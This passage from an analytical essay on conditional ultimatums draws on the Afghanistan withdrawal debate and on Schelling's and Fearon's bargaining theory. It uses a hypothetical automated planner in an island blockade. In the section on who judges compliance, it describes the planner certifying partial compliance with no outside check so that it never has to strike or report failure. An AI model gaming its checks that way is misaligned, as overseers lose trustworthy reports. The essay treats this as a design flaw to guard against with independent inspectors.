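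The language can also chain tasks, so that one task's window opens only when an earlier task is complete. If the harbor must open within 5 days and the island must be cleared within 12 days after that, the sequence can take at most 18 days, including one for the step between the tasks. The second deadline has no fixed date, but everyone knows the latest day it can fall.

The formula does not determine whether F is true. If 40 soldiers have put on police uniforms, for example, somebody still has to decide whether the island is clear.

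### Dates and conditions in Afghanistan

American governments argued for years about whether to withdraw from Afghanistan by a set date or only when certain conditions were met. The disputed date applied to the coercer's own forces, like an announced end date for the island's blockade.

In August 2017 President Trump rejected timetables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) quoted him as saying that America's enemies must never "believe they can wait us out". But in February 2020 his administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that set a timetable for withdrawal. Craft (2020) sent the text to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. The United States promised to reduce its forces to 8,600 and leave five bases within 135 days, and to remove all remaining troops within the following nine and a half months.

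The first reduction did not depend on anything the Taliban did. The rest depended on the Taliban's "commitment and action" on its promises, mainly to stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. The published text provides for no outside inspector, no test of Taliban compliance and no penalty for falling short. It leaves a ceasefire to later talks among Afghans and contains no separate promise to reduce violence. General Miller, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, nevertheless told the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) that the Taliban had failed to meet a condition to reduce violence.

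In the Department of Defense's *Taliban Remains Dangerous, Harbors al-Qaida, Joint Chiefs Chairman Says* (2021), General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Taliban had fully honored only one of its seven conditions, the one against attacking US forces. The United States, he said, had met all of its own. Trump had ordered a complete withdrawal by January 15, 2021, and then rescinded the order. Milley did not connect either decision to the Taliban's conduct. If the schedule changed regardless of that conduct, the Taliban had little reason to think that behaving better would change it.

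Critics of the date thought it had harmed America's partners and helped its enemy. General Frank McKenzie, who led US Central Command, told Congress that a "date-certain" for the end of all assistance had done psychological damage to the Afghan government and army, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. According to an opening statement before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021), the deal left the Taliban no incentive to honor it. In early 2021 a bipartisan study group had asked the new Biden administration to seek an extension of the May deadline and wanted the final withdrawal to depend on whether all parties kept their commitments, according to USIP's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Should Be Based on Progress on Peace, Study Group Says*.

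The Biden administration refused to make its withdrawal from Afghanistan depend on conditions. An official called a conditions-based approach "a recipe for staying in Afghanistan forever" in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Afghanistan* (2021). In *Remarks by President Biden on the Way Forward in Afghanistan*, Biden (2021) argued that nobody wanted to stay forever, but that supporters of staying always said "not now". He said that keeping troops there as leverage had not made diplomacy work, whether there were 98,000 or a few thousand.

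The chairman of a House hearing, in a transcript from Rev (2021), argued that the promise to leave by May 1 was the only reason the Taliban had not attacked American troops for 18 months. The Quincy Institute's *What the Afghanistan Study Group final report missed* warned that unilaterally ignoring the deadline would sabotage the peace process and draw the United States back into the fighting. Biden kept the commitment to leave but moved the date, starting the final withdrawal by May 1 and promising to finish before September 11.

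The Afghan government collapsed during that withdrawal, which fits the warning that setting a date encourages the other side to wait. But the Taliban had also outlasted the years when Washington insisted on conditions. The Diplomat's *Biden Announces Plan for US Exit From Afghan War* (2021) argued that the conditions were unobtainable and that Trump's administration had followed a timetable in practice. Nobody tried conditions with an agreed judge and a stated penalty, so we can't tell from this case how they would have worked. The Afghanistan War Commission (2025) is still examining how shifting benchmarks and unclear definitions of success affected the war, and its final report is due in August 2027.

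Biden asked supporters of conditions which conditions the United States needed, how long they would take to achieve, and what the wait would cost. These questions are also useful for drafting a conditional deadline. The island's extension clause specifies an event, a latest date and an added delay of three days, whereas a clause that extends the deadline "while progress continues" leaves all three open.

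### When the public date is firmer than the private one

If a cabinet threatens to bombard the garrison after day 10 but privately gives its planner an objective that rules out strikes, it is bluffing unless it is willing to overrule the planner. The target might discover the bluff from a leaked copy of the objective or by watching what happens when deadlines pass.

In an earlier work, *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains why a visible lack of freedom can be valuable. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller can see the bet, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A negotiator can get the same advantage by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, or one whose pay depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the further losses.

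The planner with the bare objective is close to being that last agent, since its objective doesn't penalize war. The flaw that produces late strikes would therefore also make the threat credible to a target that could read the objective. If the government adds a penalty for war or a terminal value, and the target can see the change, the threat becomes less credible.

This is a real drawback of softening the objective, but it does not justify keeping a hard deadline. Schelling warned that a commitment can fix a position the other side cannot accept, which leads to stalemate or breakdown. A target that expects an attack may also attack first. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev gives the example of a government that receives an ultimatum and can give in, attack, or let the deadline pass. It prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50 percent, and to attack first if it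 thinks the chance is higher. In that situation, a more credible threat would cause war instead of a concession.

A government will also struggle to convince anyone that its deadline is final. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that an adversary expects the government to reconsider and find a way to offer "one more chance". He argued that commitments would be worthless if a government could cancel them by announcement, so it has to lose something by backing out.

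Voters may impose part of that cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who do not want to fight have reason to avoid this growing penalty, so adversaries can learn from a leader's behavior whether that leader is willing to go to war.

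If this is right, a president who has named day 10 on television suffers politically for letting it pass, even if the planner's private objective is soft. The public threat keeps some of its force because the target has to predict what the president will do. But the president also faces pressure to overrule a planner that recommends waiting, so a soft objective does not by itself make the government patient. Skeptics question how much audience costs matter, arguing that the public cares more about the policy itself than about whether it matches an earlier threat, and that leaders usually avoid threats that would bind them.

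### Why published conditions can be credible

A government can avoid the bluff by publishing the conditions under which it will extend the deadline. Suppose the target thinks the coercer is equally likely to be firm or soft. A soft coercer grants every extension, while a firm one does so half the time, for reasons the target cannot see. The target's estimated chance that the coercer is firm falls from 50 to 33 percent after one unexplained extension, to 20 percent after two, and to 11 percent after three.

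Now suppose the coercer said in its ultimatum that it would allow three more days if half the garrison left, and half has left. A firm coercer and a soft one would both grant the extension, so the target learns nothing from it about which one it faces, and the estimate stays at 50 percent. The coercer can be flexible without looking weak as long as it refuses an extension when the target has not met the terms, because granting one then would lower the estimate to 33 percent again.

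Schelling's essay supports this reply, though it is about bargaining in general. A union that insists on a wage of exactly $2.07½ is not very convincing, because $2.02¼ would do almost as well. A union that insists on raises matching the cost of living can defend the same odd number. Similarly, a rule that grants three days for half the garrison is easier to defend than an announcement that the deadline is now day 13.

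A conditional deadline needs clear terms because, as Schelling also noted, any way out weakens a commitment. If a union can accept benefits with no clear wage equivalent, it can retreat from its wage demand without admitting it. A vague condition gives a coercer the same way out, and the target knows this.

The government can also threaten a penalty it would be willing to impose. If the planner's objective supports tightening the blockade on day 11, the cabinet can threaten to do that without bluffing. This penalty is milder than a bombardment and may create less urgency, but the target gains nothing by reading the objective, which contains the same plan as the ultimatum.

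A lapse of authority has a more uncertain effect on the target. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer cannot pay more than $16,000 because his board of directors set that limit and cannot meet again for months. His limited authority helps him because the seller has nobody else to ask. A planner whose authority ends on day 10 also lacks the authority to grant an extension, but the cabinet takes over that day. If the target expects the cabinet to be more lenient, it will wait for day 10, as critics of the Afghan date expected the Taliban to wait. If the cabinet has a reputation for harshness, the target has a reason to settle before then.

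### Who decides whether the conditions have been met

The target will look for the smallest concession that gains more time. *The Art of Commitment* compares this to a child who has been told not to go in the water and who puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, never taking a step large enough to provoke a response. If any departure from the island extended the deadline by three days, a garrison of 1,000 could gain more than eight years by sending its soldiers home one at a time. Each extension should therefore require a large withdrawal, and inspectors should subtract new arrivals from departures so that the target cannot gain extra time by bringing soldiers back and withdrawing them again.

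The planner, too, can misuse the conditions if it decides whether they have been met. Suppose it can certify partial compliance without outside confirmation, and each certificate extends the deadline by three days. Certifying has no penalty and gives the planner more chances to succeed, so it always certifies. With no limit on extensions, it never has to strike or report a failure, and the garrison can stay indefinitely if the pressure does not work.

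Outside inspectors can prevent this if they report directly to the cabinet. But their work takes time, and the ultimatum has to specify whether the clock stops during inspections. If it always stops, the target can gain days by blocking a road. If it never stops, a target that left on time could be bombed while the inspectors were still searching. A reasonable rule would stop the clock only while inspectors report that they have full access.

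A cap on extensions ensures that the process ends, but the last days before the cap are dangerous if reaching it counts as failure. Suppose every case receives the maximum of two three-day extensions, making day 16 the final date. With the original probabilities, the planner's choices depend on what happens at the cap.

| After day 16 | Days with strikes | Target leaves by day 16 | General war | Still occupied |
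|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts as a failure | 14 to 16 | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Case returns to the cabinet, scored at 0.5 or more | None | 81% | 0% | 19% |

Combining the cap with a lapse of authority removes the late strikes but leaves the cabinet to decide what to do in about one case in five. If the softer terms make the target half as likely to leave each day, the share that leaves by day 16 under pressure alone falls to 56 percent. The cabinet would then have to decide what to do in the other 44 percent of cases, each with a garrison that had already held out for 16 days.
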